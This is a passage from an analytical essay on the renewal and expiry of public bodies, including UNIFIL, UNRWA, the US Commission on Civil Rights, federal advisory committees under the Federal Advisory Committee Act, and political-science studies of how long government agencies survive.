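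A termination clause alone does not determine whether a commission ends. The 9/11 Commission had to explain a past event, and once it had done so, a further extension would have needed a new purpose. The Commission on Civil Rights was reviewing a continuing problem. Black citizens in the South still could not vote freely in 1959, and reporting this did not complete the commission's work. Its supporters had a strong case for renewal, while opponents of civil rights laws had a clear interest in letting it lapse.

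In 1983 the commission's expiry date was used as leverage in a dispute over who would sit on it. *Rights Commission's Life Extended After 18-Hour Lapse in Authorization* (Mirga, 1983) reported that President Reagan had fired three of the six commissioners to appoint people closer to his views on school desegregation and affirmative action. The dispute over his nominees held up a simple renewal bill in the Senate. The commission's authorization expired on 30 September, and it spent the next sixty days winding down. Eight days before it ceased to exist at midnight on 29 November, it published a report criticizing the administration's enforcement of civil rights law.

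About eighteen hours later Reagan signed a bill creating a new commission with the same name. The compromise increased the membership from six to eight. The President would choose four, including the chairman, and the leaders of the two houses of Congress would choose the other four. Reagan kept the chairman and the staff director, and congressional leaders were expected to bring back two of the three commissioners he had fired.

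The commission was legally new, but it would probably count as the same body under the international lawyers' rule on successors. The lapse caused little direct harm, but the new commission risked having no business meeting until late January because Congress had adjourned without making its appointments.

The interruption showed that an expiry date can give a president leverage over a body whose reports he dislikes. Reagan did not need Congress to abolish it, because once the renewal bill stalled, the commission's supporters had to give him seats to get it back.

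Congress later set the commission to expire on 30 September 1996. It did not renew the authorization after that date but has continued to fund the commission every year. The commission has outlived its mandate if the expiry date is the test, though each year's funding can also be read as a renewal.

### Ending the UN force in Lebanon

The Security Council created the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in March 1978, after an Israeli invasion, and gave it a six-month mandate. The force was to confirm that Israel had withdrawn, restore peace, and help the Lebanese government regain control of the south. Israel completed its withdrawal in 2000, and the UN confirmed it, but the force stayed because the other two tasks were unfinished.

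After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, the UN Security Council expanded UNIFIL's mandate to include helping keep Hezbollah from building military positions in southern Lebanon. According to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026), Israel cites the bases Hezbollah built there as proof that the force failed.

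For decades the UN Security Council routinely renewed the mandate of its Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL). In August 2025 the United States, Israel's closest ally, forced the Council to set an end date. Resolution 2790 extended the mandate one last time, to 31 December 2026, and ordered the force to withdraw within the following year. Sixteen months' notice should have been enough to arrange a replacement.

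In March 2026 Hezbollah and Israel went to war again, and Israel invaded Lebanon. At the height of the fighting, about 1.2 million people in Lebanon had left their homes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN reaffirms push for Lebanon stability* (2026). A ceasefire paused the war in June, but Israeli troops still hold a zone about ten kilometers deep along the border. The UN force created in 1978 to oversee an Israeli withdrawal from southern Lebanon is therefore due to leave while Israeli troops are there again.

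Lebanon asked for a temporary extension of UNIFIL. Most Security Council members, but not all, strongly supported one at a closed meeting in August, according to diplomats familiar with the discussion (Naharnet, *'Strong support' at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period*, 2026). The American ambassador did not say whether he supported an extension, which mattered more than the number of members in favor because the United States can veto a resolution. In November, six weeks before the end date, the Council declared its support for the mission without naming a replacement (Kossaify, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, 2026).

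On 1 January 2027 UNIFIL will lose its power to patrol and observe as it does now. It may still protect and keep watch around its own people and bases, and help to protect civilians and deliver aid where it can, according to Libnanews' *UNIFIL* (2026). Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, warns of a security vacuum.

France has proposed a partial solution, a draft resolution that keeps the end date but lets the departing troops also clear mines and monitor the ceasefire, according to the text in Lebanon24's *النص الحرفي للمسودة الفرنسية للقرار الدولي بشأن لبنان* (2026). A later version, which Al Jadeed's *دمج اتفاق الإطار بالقرار 1701* (2026) summarized in early December, also ends the mandate on 31 December. In Fakti's *Lebanon seeks another six months for UN mission* (2026), Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, admits that six more months would not settle what comes after the force, but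 says they would give governments time to agree on it.

Washington has objected to the French proposals for UNIFIL. A State Department spokesman told Asharq Al-Awsat (*واشنطن تعترض بشدة على المقترحات الفرنسية لـ«اليونيفيل»*) that nobody would impose new arrangements on southern Lebanon from outside, and that both Israel and Lebanon must accept any monitor. The newspaper could not establish whether the Americans opposed only the French text or any replacement force. By early December the Council had not voted on either.

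Because the force had an expiry date, its supporters needed a new resolution to keep it, and one veto could block that resolution. If the Council had made the mandate open-ended, as the Assembly did with UNHCR, its opponents would have needed a resolution to close it, and France or another permanent member could have vetoed that.

### Continuing need or a way to avoid a solution

The six renewed bodies had different supporters and faced different kinds of refusal.

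| Body | First term | Who sought renewal | Who could refuse | The day after expiry | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNRWA | Relief until the end of 1950 | Host countries and most UN members | A majority of the Assembly; donors, by not paying | Schools and clinics lose their legal authority | Remains |
| UNHCR | Three years | Most UN members | A majority of the Assembly | No UN office for refugees in general | Remains, with different refugees |
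| FATF | About a year, to report | Its member governments | A member, by blocking consensus | Joint inspections stop | Remains, in new forms |
| UNIFIL | Six months | Lebanon and most Council members | Any of five permanent members | Patrols stop; troops leave within a year | Has returned |
| Commission on Civil Rights | Two years, plus sixty days | Members of Congress | Either house; the President, by veto | In 1983, a new commission within a day | Remains in part |
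| New York commission | Five years | The state legislature | Either house; the governor, by veto | Commissioners lose their powers | Remains, but prosecutors also handle it |

The strongest argument for renewal is that the original problem remained, at least in part, in every case. Relief agencies and peacekeepers also have little control over when the problem ends. In December 1950 UNRWA could not send refugees home, compensate them or make governments contribute. Closing on time would have cut off aid to people who were not responsible for those failures. A short first term may also have been more a political promise than a forecast. Governments that would not have paid for a permanent refugee office in 1950 agreed to a three-year one, and renewal let them decide again once they knew that refugees were still coming.

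But almost any public problem remains in part, so a body with a broad enough purpose can always pass this test. People who benefit from a body can also use the remaining problem as a reason to avoid harder choices. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, made that argument about UNRWA in January 2018, saying that it perpetuates the refugee problem and that its work should pass to UNHCR. The Palestine Liberation Organization sees the agency as essential to Palestinians keeping their refugee status, according to World Israel News. Both sides think the agency helps to preserve that status, though they disagree about whether the status is a right or an obstacle.

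The resolutions give this criticism some support. When the Assembly renewed the agency in 1950, it also set up a fund of at least $30 million to provide permanent homes for refugees and end relief. In 2025 it set a new end date and called on donors to meet the agency's needs until there is a just resolution, but it included no comparable plan for reaching one. Repeated renewal may have made such a plan seem unnecessary, but it is at least as likely that wars and failed negotiations made one impossible. The resolutions don't show which explanation is right.

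Most of the official objections to UNRWA in 2025 were about its alleged ties to terrorism. JNS's *Israel says no to UN resolution demanding it work with UNRWA* (2025) reported that Israel's ambassador called the agency a hotbed of terrorism and that the American mission said Hamas had completely penetrated it. The agency's head replied that the International Court of Justice had found the claims of infiltration unsubstantiated. If the accusations were true, they would be a reason to reform the agency or give its work to another body, but they would not show that Palestinians needed fewer schools or that renewal had delayed a settlement.

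A deadline pressures people only if closure would hurt them. If UNRWA closed, refugees would immediately lose services and host governments would face new expenses, but neither could produce a settlement alone. Israel, which would have to be part of any settlement, wants the agency closed, so the threat of closure gives it no reason to compromise.

The Lebanese case supports the same conclusion. The end date did push governments to act. France drafted a resolution, G7 foreign ministers discussed a successor in November, and Lebanon and its parliament lobbied the Council. But those who feared the force's departure worked hardest, while Israel and the United States, which regarded the force as a failure, could wait. Lebanon and Israel did make commitments about Hezbollah's weapons and Israeli withdrawal in the framework agreement of June 2026, but that agreement followed a war and American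 mediation, so it's hard to credit the deadline.

Reagan had the same advantage in 1983, when he was willing to let the Commission on Civil Rights close. Its supporters in Congress wanted to keep it, so they let him appoint half of its members.

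## The Federal Advisory Committee Act and its two-year limit, 1972 to 2024

President Kennedy set a two-year limit on federal advisory committees by executive order in 1962, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act put it into law from 5 January 1973. The Act also gave the public a list of the committees and a right to attend their meetings. These additions changed how committees worked, but the limit rarely closed a committee that its agency wanted to keep. A cabinet secretary can renew a committee with a signature that few people outside the department will notice, whereas the UN General Assembly renews its agency for Palestine refugees by a recorded vote, after a debate in which opponents can attack it.

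### One committee from charter to expiry

Suppose that in the autumn of 1996 the Department of the Interior wants advice on where to build avalanche warning stations. One of its bureaus proposes an Avalanche Warning Committee of ten snow scientists and mountain guides. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, any panel, task force or similar group counts as an advisory committee if a law, the President or an agency sets it up or uses it to get advice. Groups made up entirely of full-time federal employees do not count, and committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve are exempt. The mountain guides are not federal employees, so the bureau has to follow the Act.

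The staff write a charter and a letter of justification. The charter needed ten entries at the time, three fewer than today. It has to give a termination date only if the committee will end in less than two years. In the letter, the staff explain why the committee is essential, why neither the department nor an existing committee could do the work, and how they will balance the membership.

Both documents go to the Committee Management Secretariat. Congress placed this small office in OMB, the White House budget office, and in 1977 President Carter moved its duties to the General Services Administration (GSA). The Secretariat reviews the documents and gives its opinion, within fifteen days if possible, but it can't stop the department from going ahead. The Secretary of the Interior then determines that the committee is in the public interest and announces it in the Federal Register. Once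 the department has filed the charter with the congressional committees that oversee it, the guides and scientists may meet.

A federal employee calls each meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The department normally announces the meeting fifteen days ahead, and anyone may come or send a written statement. The chairman certifies detailed minutes. The department can close a meeting only on certain grounds, such as classified information or personal privacy, and must give its reasons in writing. Once a year the bureau reports to the Secretariat on the committee's meetings and costs, and recommends whether to continue, merge or end it. The Secretariat is also supposed to do its own annual review of every committee.

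If the department files the charter on 1 December 1996, the committee expires on 1 December 1998. Suppose the members deliver their map of station sites in the summer of 1998. If the department then does nothing, the committee ends in December. If the bureau wants the same people to advise on the wording of avalanche warnings, its staff write another charter and another letter, and the Secretary signs a renewal before 1 December. The committee then has until December 2000.

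### Renewal by signature and exemption by law

Under the Act, a committee "shall terminate not later than the expiration of the two-year period" after its creation, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The President or the official who created a committee may renew it by "appropriate action" before the period ends. Unlike Kennedy's order, the Act sets no public-interest test for renewals. A renewed committee must file a new charter, however, so members of Congress and the public can at least see the renewal.

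The other exception covers a committee that Congress created by law, if its duration is "otherwise provided for by law". Some statutory committees have no end date for this reason. If Congress wrote the Avalanche Warning Committee into a parks law and exempted it from the two-year limit, the Secretary could no longer let it lapse. The department would still have to file a new charter every two years, and the committee could not act until it did, but the department would not be deciding whether the committee should exist.

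The Act leaves Congress to decide whether statutory committees are needed. Legislators are supposed to check whether an agency or an existing committee could do the work before creating a new one, and to review it continually afterwards. Gage (1977), in *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, found that most congressional committees did this only sporadically. The House had no central list showing which of its committees oversaw which advisory bodies, and the Senate's list was badly out of date. OMB officials told GAO in the mid-1970s that they gave little attention to statutory and presidential committees, and agencies hesitated to propose closing a committee when that would take a new law.

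### The host agency's case for its own committee

The limit had its first full test in January 1975, when it reached the committees that existed when the Act took effect, except those whose duration was set by law. During that year 127 committees expired. Agencies abolished another 101, including 52 similar committees in a single agency. They also merged five and created 272. At the end of 1975 the government had 1,267 committees, 25 more than a year earlier.

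Roughly one in five committees ended each year in 1974 and 1975, but agencies created new ones about as fast. Agencies also renewed some committees that were obvious candidates for closure. One agency set up a committee in January 1973 and renewed it in January 1975, although it had not met in 1974 and had cost $320 that year. It did not meet in 1975 either.

GAO visited five agencies to see how such renewals happened. Each agency's committee management officer reported having neither the authority nor the expertise to decide which committees should continue. These officers relied on the program officials who wanted a committee's advice to write the case for keeping it. Two common justifications were that a committee provided expertise and that it gave the agency a contact point with outside groups, which almost any committee with qualified members could do. For inactive committees, officials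 sometimes cited future usefulness.

One agency held special meetings at which program officials defended their committees. GAO staff attended three of these meetings and thought the officials were explaining the committees' activities rather than looking critically at whether to continue them.

OMB could have challenged renewals, but it sent no letters refusing them in 1974 or 1975 and sent its first two in early 1976. Officials at three agencies estimated that it also orally refused 27 new or renewed committees between January 1974 and May 1976, but 25 of those were at one agency. OMB's staff had little time for the work. Four of its budget examiners spent between three and ten days a year on all their committee reviews. Approving a renewal took a phone call, while another official recalled needing about ten working days of negotiation and paperwork to persuade an agency to close one committee.

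By law OMB could only recommend, but agencies had always obeyed when it objected, which one official attributed to fear of repercussions. OMB reviews every agency's budget, while GSA has no comparable power over other departments, so the Secretariat's objections probably carried less weight after Carter moved it to GSA in 1977.

GSA gave agencies' proposals little scrutiny. In October 1988 GAO reported on 114 proposals to create, re-create or renew committees. GSA had agreed to all of them, although 52 lacked information that the law or GSA's own regulations required. Ten years later GAO checked 203 charters. GSA had agreed to every one, in five days on average, although 36 percent were incomplete.

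The item most often missing from those charters was the time the committee needed to carry out its purpose, which 33 of them left blank. GSA replied that 95 percent of the charters it received were for continuing committees, and that it assumed two years where an agency gave no period. GAO answered that Congress had asked for an estimate partly so that agencies would think at the start about how long the job should take. Four years earlier, in a 1994 circular quoted by the Congressional Research Service, OMB had similarly advised agencies that committees should "get down to the public's business, complete it and then go out of ...".

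GSA had some excuse, because in 1997 the Secretariat had eight employees for 963 committees, and its officials said they lacked the program knowledge to judge whether, for example, a panel on coal research was still useful. GAO accepted that they might lack this knowledge but thought they could at least ask why a committee had stopped meeting, which they generally hadn't done. In the 1987 fiscal year, 86 committees held no meetings, and 32 of those had not met the year before. The agencies recommended continuing all 86, and GSA agreed without asking about the 26 for which it had no explanation.

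Some of those 86 committees had good reasons for not meeting, including 28 that were new. Two statutory committees from GAO's earlier review had not met for two years, yet one of them began meeting in the spring of 1976, so a long gap between meetings doesn't prove that a committee is useless. Others seemed to be no longer needed, including 16 with nothing on their agenda. GSA did not know which committees had good reasons for not meeting and which were no longer needed.

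A host agency also gained little by closing an inactive committee. The 86 committees together cost about $535,000, or some $6,200 each, mostly for staff time spent on letters and calls to members. Closing a discretionary committee saved that sum, but the agency would need a new determination and public notice to bring it back, and some members would presumably be annoyed. Signing the renewal avoided these problems. Habit probably explains more of these renewals than self-interest does, since nobody gains much from a committee that never meets.

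### Open meetings, records and a reliable list

The list of committees was the Act's clearest success. In 1970 a House subcommittee could only estimate the number of advisory bodies. The government's report for 1974, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Committees and Boards* (1975), gives a total of 1,242 committees, with their costs, members and meetings by agency. That total includes 69 older committees that agencies had failed to report before. When GAO asked GSA in 1997 for the latest annual report on each of 1,000 committees, GSA produced all but 22. It has since put its records in a public online database.

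Other records were slower to improve. The Act required the Library of Congress to keep charters and committee reports for the public. According to Gage, the library at first kept them in a large cardboard box, and about a quarter of the charters for committees in the 1973 report were missing. GSA often sent its annual reports to the President late and had missed eight deadlines by 1998, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). The President is also supposed to tell Congress within a year what he will do about the recommendations of a committee that advises him. GAO looked for thirteen such replies due on reports from 1995 and 1996 and found that agencies had sent none. Six of the nine officials responsible did not know about the rule.

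Public notice of committee meetings improved during 1974. In July, 47 percent of notices gave less than the required fifteen days' warning, and by December only 9 percent did. But agencies closed half of all committee meetings in 1974 and 1975, wholly or in part. Congress narrowed the grounds for closing meetings in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which stopped agencies from closing a meeting because members would discuss internal government memoranda. Even so, agencies closed 71.1 percent of meetings in the 2015 fiscal year.

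That figure looks worse than it is, because most of the closed meetings were held by panels advising on grants. Their members discuss unpublished research plans and the abilities of named applicants, which few applicants would want made public. For committees that advise on policy, the Act replaced the industry-only sessions of the 1950s and 1960s with announced meetings that a reporter or a rival company could attend.

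An agency could avoid these duties by using a group that did not count as a committee. The Civil Aeronautics Board acknowledged that a group of its advisers came under the Act only after losing a lawsuit. GAO found an agency of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare using 18 groups without charters for essentially the same work as its chartered committees. In 1975 a federal judge ruled that the Act did not cover a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that advised the government under contract. In 2016 the House passed a bill to cover subcommittees and contractor-run committees, which were still exempt, but the Senate did not act on it. The official count of chartered committees is therefore exact, but it is too low as a count of outside advisers in general.

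### Committee numbers and costs since 1972

The figures in the table come from Gage, the government's annual reports, GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Committees | Members | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,439 | not given | $50 million |
| 1974 | 1,242 | 22,702 | $42 million |
| 1975 | 1,267 | about 25,000 | $52 million |
| 1987 | 992 | 19,837 | $79 million |
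| 1993 | 1,305 | 28,317 | $144 million |
| 1997 | 963 | 36,586 | $178 million |
| 2015 | 1,009 | 72,200 | $368 million |

The counts for 1974 and 1975 cover committees that existed on 31 December, while the later series probably includes every committee that existed at any point in the year. GAO's 1988 report gives 1,519 committees for 1975, which is 252 more than the year-end count, and this difference is close to the 233 committees that ended that year. In the later series, the number fell from 1,519 in 1975 to 947 in 1982, rose to 1,305 in 1993 and fell again to 963 in 1997. Between 2011 and 2015 it stayed between 989 and 1,029.

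The Act may explain some of the early fall. The number of committees dropped by 189, or 13 percent, between 1972 and 1973, when the Act came into force and OMB carried out its first review. But the two-year limit alone didn't stop growth. The number rose by 28 percent from 1988 to 1993, when the limit was fully in force. Agencies might have created even more committees without the Act, since they would not have had to write charters or open the meetings, but nobody can measure that.

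The average committee also grew, from 21 members in 1988 to 38 in 1997 and about 72 in 2015. Some of that growth reflects better reporting, because GSA had been leaving out several thousand members at the Department of Health and Human Services in the mid-1990s. The cost per committee rose from about $91,000 in 1988 to $364,000 in 2015, without adjusting for inflation. Pay for the federal staff who supported the committees made up 56 percent of the total cost in 2015.

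Two features of the 2015 figures help explain why the total is so steady. First, laws required 53.4 percent of the 1,009 committees, or about 539, and a cabinet secretary could not close any of these by letting a charter lapse. Second, most of the members and meetings dealt with grants. A panel that reviews medical research proposals gets a new batch each year, so its work will last as long as the government pays for research. By the need test these panels are permanent, and a two-year limit adds paperwork without seriously raising the question of whether to close them. The limit suits a committee with one task to finish, such as our invented avalanche group, which has a single map to draw.

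### Carter's review of 1977

On 25 February 1977, five weeks after taking office, President Carter wrote to department heads that many advisory committees "have outlived their usefulness". He ordered a zero-based review, in which officials had to justify each committee from scratch. He hoped for a sharp reduction but set no number.

The Department of Energy cut its advisory committees by about a third between its opening in October 1977 and early 1979, according to GAO's *Use, Cost, Purpose, and Makeup of Department of Energy Advisory Committees* (1979). Part of that reduction came from combining committees it had inherited from the older agencies whose work it took over. Many of the remaining charters were vague about objectives and scope, which would make it hard to tell later whether a committee had finished. GAO also reported that the Census Bureau closed a committee on state and local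 statistics in June 1977, a year and a half after forming it by merging two others. Census officials said they ended committees when they could get the advice elsewhere.

The number of federal advisory committees fell by 38 percent between 1975 and its low point in 1982. Carter's review probably contributed, but Ronald Reagan had been president for a year by then. By 1993 the number had risen by 38 percent from the 1982 low, with the same two-year renewals in force throughout.

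### Clinton's one-third cut and its ceiling

President Clinton complained in 1993 that committees were growing "like kudzu", according to Government Executive's *Advisory committees dwindle, but costs don't* (1998). On 10 February, he ordered agencies to cut their discretionary committees by at least a third before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. Anyone who wanted a new discretionary committee had to show a compelling need, according to GSA's list of *Statutes and Related Legislation*. OMB then gave each agency a ceiling, for a total of 534 committees across the government. At first, OMB also had to approve every new discretionary committee, but in 1995 it dropped that requirement for agencies below their ceilings.

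Only 28 of 64 departments and agencies had made the full cut by the deadline at the end of September 1993, GAO told a House subcommittee in 1997. But the ceilings stayed, and the number of discretionary committees fell 36 percent over the next three years, from 833 to 530, and then to 491 in 1997. Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, reported 460 for 1998 and called this a reduction of 43 percent, measured from a lower starting figure of 801.

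Clinton's order met its target about three years late and held it for the rest of the decade. Each agency had a cap, and the office that monitored the cap also handled the agency's budget. The two-year limit had neither a cap nor monitoring by a budget office.

The order did not touch committees that Congress or an earlier president had required. There were 472 of these in both 1993 and 1997, so the whole fall in the total came from discretionary committees. By 2015 the number required by law had by itself reached about 539. Congress had added committees, and the total was back above 1,000, although agencies had kept the discretionary ones below the ceiling, at no more than 470.

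The savings did not appear either. Costs rose from $144 million in 1993 to $178 million in 1997, and the number of members rose by 29 percent. According to the GAO testimony, the number of meetings had also gone up. Agencies may have merged committees or given the remaining ones more to do. A ceiling on the number of committees gives an official a reason to combine two panels of fifteen into one panel of thirty, which lowers the count but saves little.

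### The 2011 proposal to drop the ceiling

In December 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, made eleven recommendations on the Act. One was to remove the ceiling on agency committees. Another was that any law creating an advisory committee should state the committee's mission, duration, membership balance and budget.

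The experience of the 1990s gives the proposal some support. The ceiling counted committees without regard to their cost or value, so a panel that had not met for two years used as much of an agency's allowance as one that met monthly. An agency at its limit that needed advice on a new problem had to close or merge committees or ask OMB for an exception. It could also turn to contractors or groups outside the Act, but the public would then lose the open meetings and minutes. The Conference's proposal on new laws dealt with the part of the system that no ceiling had covered. Requiring Congress to set a duration for each committee would make it consider at least once when the committee should end.

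The case for keeping the ceiling is that the number of discretionary committees rose from 696 in 1988 to 833 in 1993, when agencies faced only the two-year limit, and fell once OMB set numerical limits. If the White House had dropped the ceiling without a better renewal test, the number would probably have climbed again, and the Conference's other proposals were mostly about openness and ethics. The ceiling was crude, but it was the only rule that had demonstrably kept the number down for more than a few years.

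### Trump's order of 2019

On 14 June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to close, by 30 September, at least a third of the committees they had created themselves. The order also capped such committees at 350 across the government, and agencies needed OMB's permission to create any beyond that. Thomas (2019) set out the details a week later in *Trump Order Requires Science Agencies to Cull Advisory Panels*.

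Agencies were to look first at committees that federal regulations already required them to close, such as those with an obsolete subject or excessive costs. The order's quota implied that agencies had not been applying these rules, and GAO's findings from 1977 to 1998 suggest that this suspicion was fair. But a quota of a third is not evidence that a third of the committees were useless, and an agency that had already closed the committees it didn't need would have to close some that it did.

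The order's broad exemptions covered committees that a law or a president had established, panels that review grant and contract applications, and panels on consumer product safety. The order also exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and any agency with fewer than three eligible committees. Agencies could count committees they had closed since Trump took office in January 2017 toward the required cuts, and could ask OMB to spare others. They also had to submit plans by 1 August for committees required by law, including any legislation needed to end them. Much of the permanent work was therefore safe, and the pressure to cut fell on policy and planning committees.

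Science agencies had several old advisory committees. The High Energy Physics Advisory Panel has advised the government on particle accelerators and related projects since the 1960s, before the Act, and on two-year terms would have needed more than twenty renewals by 2019. The Nuclear Science Advisory Committee has written long-range plans since 1979. No law or presidential order protected either one, but both were plausibly still needed, because large research machines take many years to plan and build and somebody has to compare the competing proposals. The physicists on such panels also have an interest in government spending on physics. That is a reason to publish their advice and balance the membership, but a weaker reason to close the panels, since the department would still have to ask physicists.

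Thomas expected that complying with the order would disrupt how most science agencies took advice unless they obtained waivers. The order was in force for about nineteen months. President Biden revoked it, including its cap of 350 committees, on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, along with several other Trump orders on regulation. Congress reorganized the Act within the US Code in December 2022 and kept the two-year limit. Agencies continued to renew their committees two years at a time until the closures of 2025.

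## How long government organizations live: studies since 1976

The physicists' panel on particle accelerators, which has advised Washington since the 1960s, fits a common belief that government bodies almost never end. Few researchers had checked that belief with numbers before 1976, when Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, published *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He found that most federal organizations survived for decades. Later researchers have reported much higher death rates, partly because they followed different bodies and partly because they disagree about when an organization has ended.

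### Kaufman's count of 1923 and 1973

Kaufman listed the organizations that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Twenty-seven, or about 15 percent, had disappeared, which implies a starting group of about 180 and a hazard rate, or yearly chance of ending, of about a third of one percent. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, compares the 27 with a total of 421, which probably counts every organization present in either year.

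Kaufman thought organizations lived long mainly because they adapted to changes around them. He also expected large ones to be hard to close. A founding law might protect an organization, since only Congress can undo it, but he found no difference between organizations created by Congress and those created by executive order. The dangers he saw included rivals for the same budget, political opponents and an agency's own mistakes. Reason's review, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, interprets his answer to the title question as yes. Lewis reads him more cautiously, as saying that agencies can end but are generally quite durable.

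Kaufman acknowledged that his method favored old organizations. An agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 appeared on neither list. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression, produced many such agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal organizations that began between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and 54 percent had lasted twelve years or less. About 34 had therefore opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates, although he would have left many of them out anyway because they were outside the departments.

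### Lewis and the change of party

David Lewis, also a political scientist, studied new agencies instead of old ones, following 426 that began between 1946 and 1997. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which has an appendix of closed agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but his counts make it 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies in his main analysis existed for a combined 6,477 years, so about 3.9 percent ended in an average year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

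Lewis suspected that politics caused many of these endings. People who fail to stop the creation of an agency may try again once they hold power, so he checked each year whether the party in control was the same one as when the agency began. Under a president of the other party, an agency's hazard rate was about 67 percent higher. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because opponents of closure then had less power to block it. Lewis calculated that the hazard rate more than tripled after a complete change of party control, and that an agency was then about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

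Interest explains these results better than habit does. An agency seems safest while the people who wanted it are in office, but the president's party would make little difference if agencies continued mainly because nobody examined them. Need is harder to judge because the parties disagree about it. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties accepted that there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganize the corporation and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

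The New Deal organizations complicate the party explanation. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress during 83 percent of the closures, and the Reagan administration, which promised to cut bureaucracy, closed none. This is partly because most of the closures came before Republicans regained either branch, and partly because some of the work had ended. The eight relief organizations lasted about 8 years on average, presumably because the emergency passed, while the other 55 lasted about 31.

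Contrary to Kaufman, Lewis also found that agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. In wartime, when presidents reorganize the government, agencies ended at about two and a half times the peacetime rate.

### The risk at different ages

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". He reasoned that a bureau builds stronger ties over time with the groups it serves. If he was right, a bureau's risk of dying is highest at the start and falls every year. In theories of agency design, by contrast, politicians who create an agency try to protect it from their opponents, so the risk should be lowest at the start and rise as the founding coalition breaks up.

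Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure rises and then falls, and tested it on Lewis's agencies. Their model describes a politician who has created an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or follow her wishes. She learns mostly from rare and usually bad events, such as a scandal or an accident. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so she waits to learn more. She has little evidence in the first few years, so few agencies close. The risk rises as failures come to light, then falls for agencies that get through this period without a serious failure, because she has less reason to close them.

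The data matched this pattern. Over an agency's first fifty years, the hazard rate peaked at five years. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high and, as Lewis had reported earlier, under divided government.

The deficit result is surprising because politicians usually justify closures as savings. But a closure costs money at first. The government has to give staff severance pay, win over the agency's supporters, often by spending on something else, and find another office to run the programs that continue. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, defending her department before Congress in 1996, said most of its work would go on even if Congress abolished it. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study which estimated that an earlier proposal would save only $3.5 million, by eliminating her office and staff. Later evidence on deficits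 is mixed, and one study that repeated the test found no significant effect.

These costs hardly apply to advisory committees, so an official who kept renewing an idle one was not waiting because closure was expensive.

The peak at five years matters for the formula for expected life, T / (1 − p), which assumes the same chance of renewal, p, at every expiry. Suppose a type of committee with two-year terms has these invented chances instead:

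| Age at expiry | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of renewal | 95% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The expected life is about 30 years. The first renewal rate alone would give 40 years, and the third alone would give 10. The 30-year average combines the roughly 42 percent of committees that close by their eighth year with the rest, which are expected to last another 40 years on average.

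Sorting, as in the earlier example where the easily closed committees went first, can explain a fall in the curve but not a rise. If each agency's risk stayed constant throughout its life, the rate for the whole group could only stay level or fall. The rise to year five therefore means that at least some agencies became more vulnerable as they aged. The decline afterwards may be partly due to sorting, so it is weaker evidence that age itself protects an agency.

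If advisory committees followed the same curve, the first renewal under a two-year limit would come due before officials had learned much about the committee. They would probably approve it almost automatically, and by the third renewal, when they knew more, the paperwork might already be routine.

### Design, adaptation and crowding in 142 agencies

Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and several colleagues later built another dataset from the same directory. It covers 142 agencies that the *Manual* listed as independent, meaning outside the cabinet departments, for at least one year between 1935 and 2011. By the end of 2011, 74 of them (52 percent) had ended.

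Some results matched Lewis's. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, found that agencies in the lowest quarter by budget had about three times the hazard rate of the others. They also ranked agencies' legal basis in four steps, from an act of Congress down to a departmental order, and found that each step down raised the rate by more than half.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether agencies survive by adapting, as Kaufman had thought. They counted the purposes added to and removed from each agency's description in the annual *Manual*. Forty-two agencies never changed their stated mission, while thirteen changed it at least twenty times. Overall, changing the mission made no significant difference to survival.

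The timing of a mission change did matter. An agency that changed its mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting it had more than seven times the usual hazard rate, and one that did so two years before had about four times the usual rate. An agency that changed its mission two years after the law had only about an eighth of the usual rate. The researchers suggest that an unprompted change attracts political attention and makes an agency look as if it has problems, so they advise waiting for a clear order.

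The finding suggests that staff may not always keep an organization alive by looking for new tasks. New tasks may help when the organization's creators assign them, as the member governments of the Financial Action Task Force did with terrorist financing, but an agency that chooses them itself may put itself at risk. The evidence is thin, because changes a year ahead of a law appear in only about one percent of the yearly records, or roughly fifty cases. The cause may also run the other way, since an agency that hears of a hostile bill has good reason to rewrite its mission to try to stop it.

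van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, used the same agencies to test whether crowding shortens their lives. The idea comes from research on businesses. A few restaurants in a district help each other by attracting customers, but beyond some number they compete for the same customers and some close. Agencies compete for budgets and political support instead. The researchers found that the hazard rate fell as the number of independent agencies grew to 66 and rose after that. Above the threshold, a 10 percent increase in the number of agencies raised the rate by about 19 percent.

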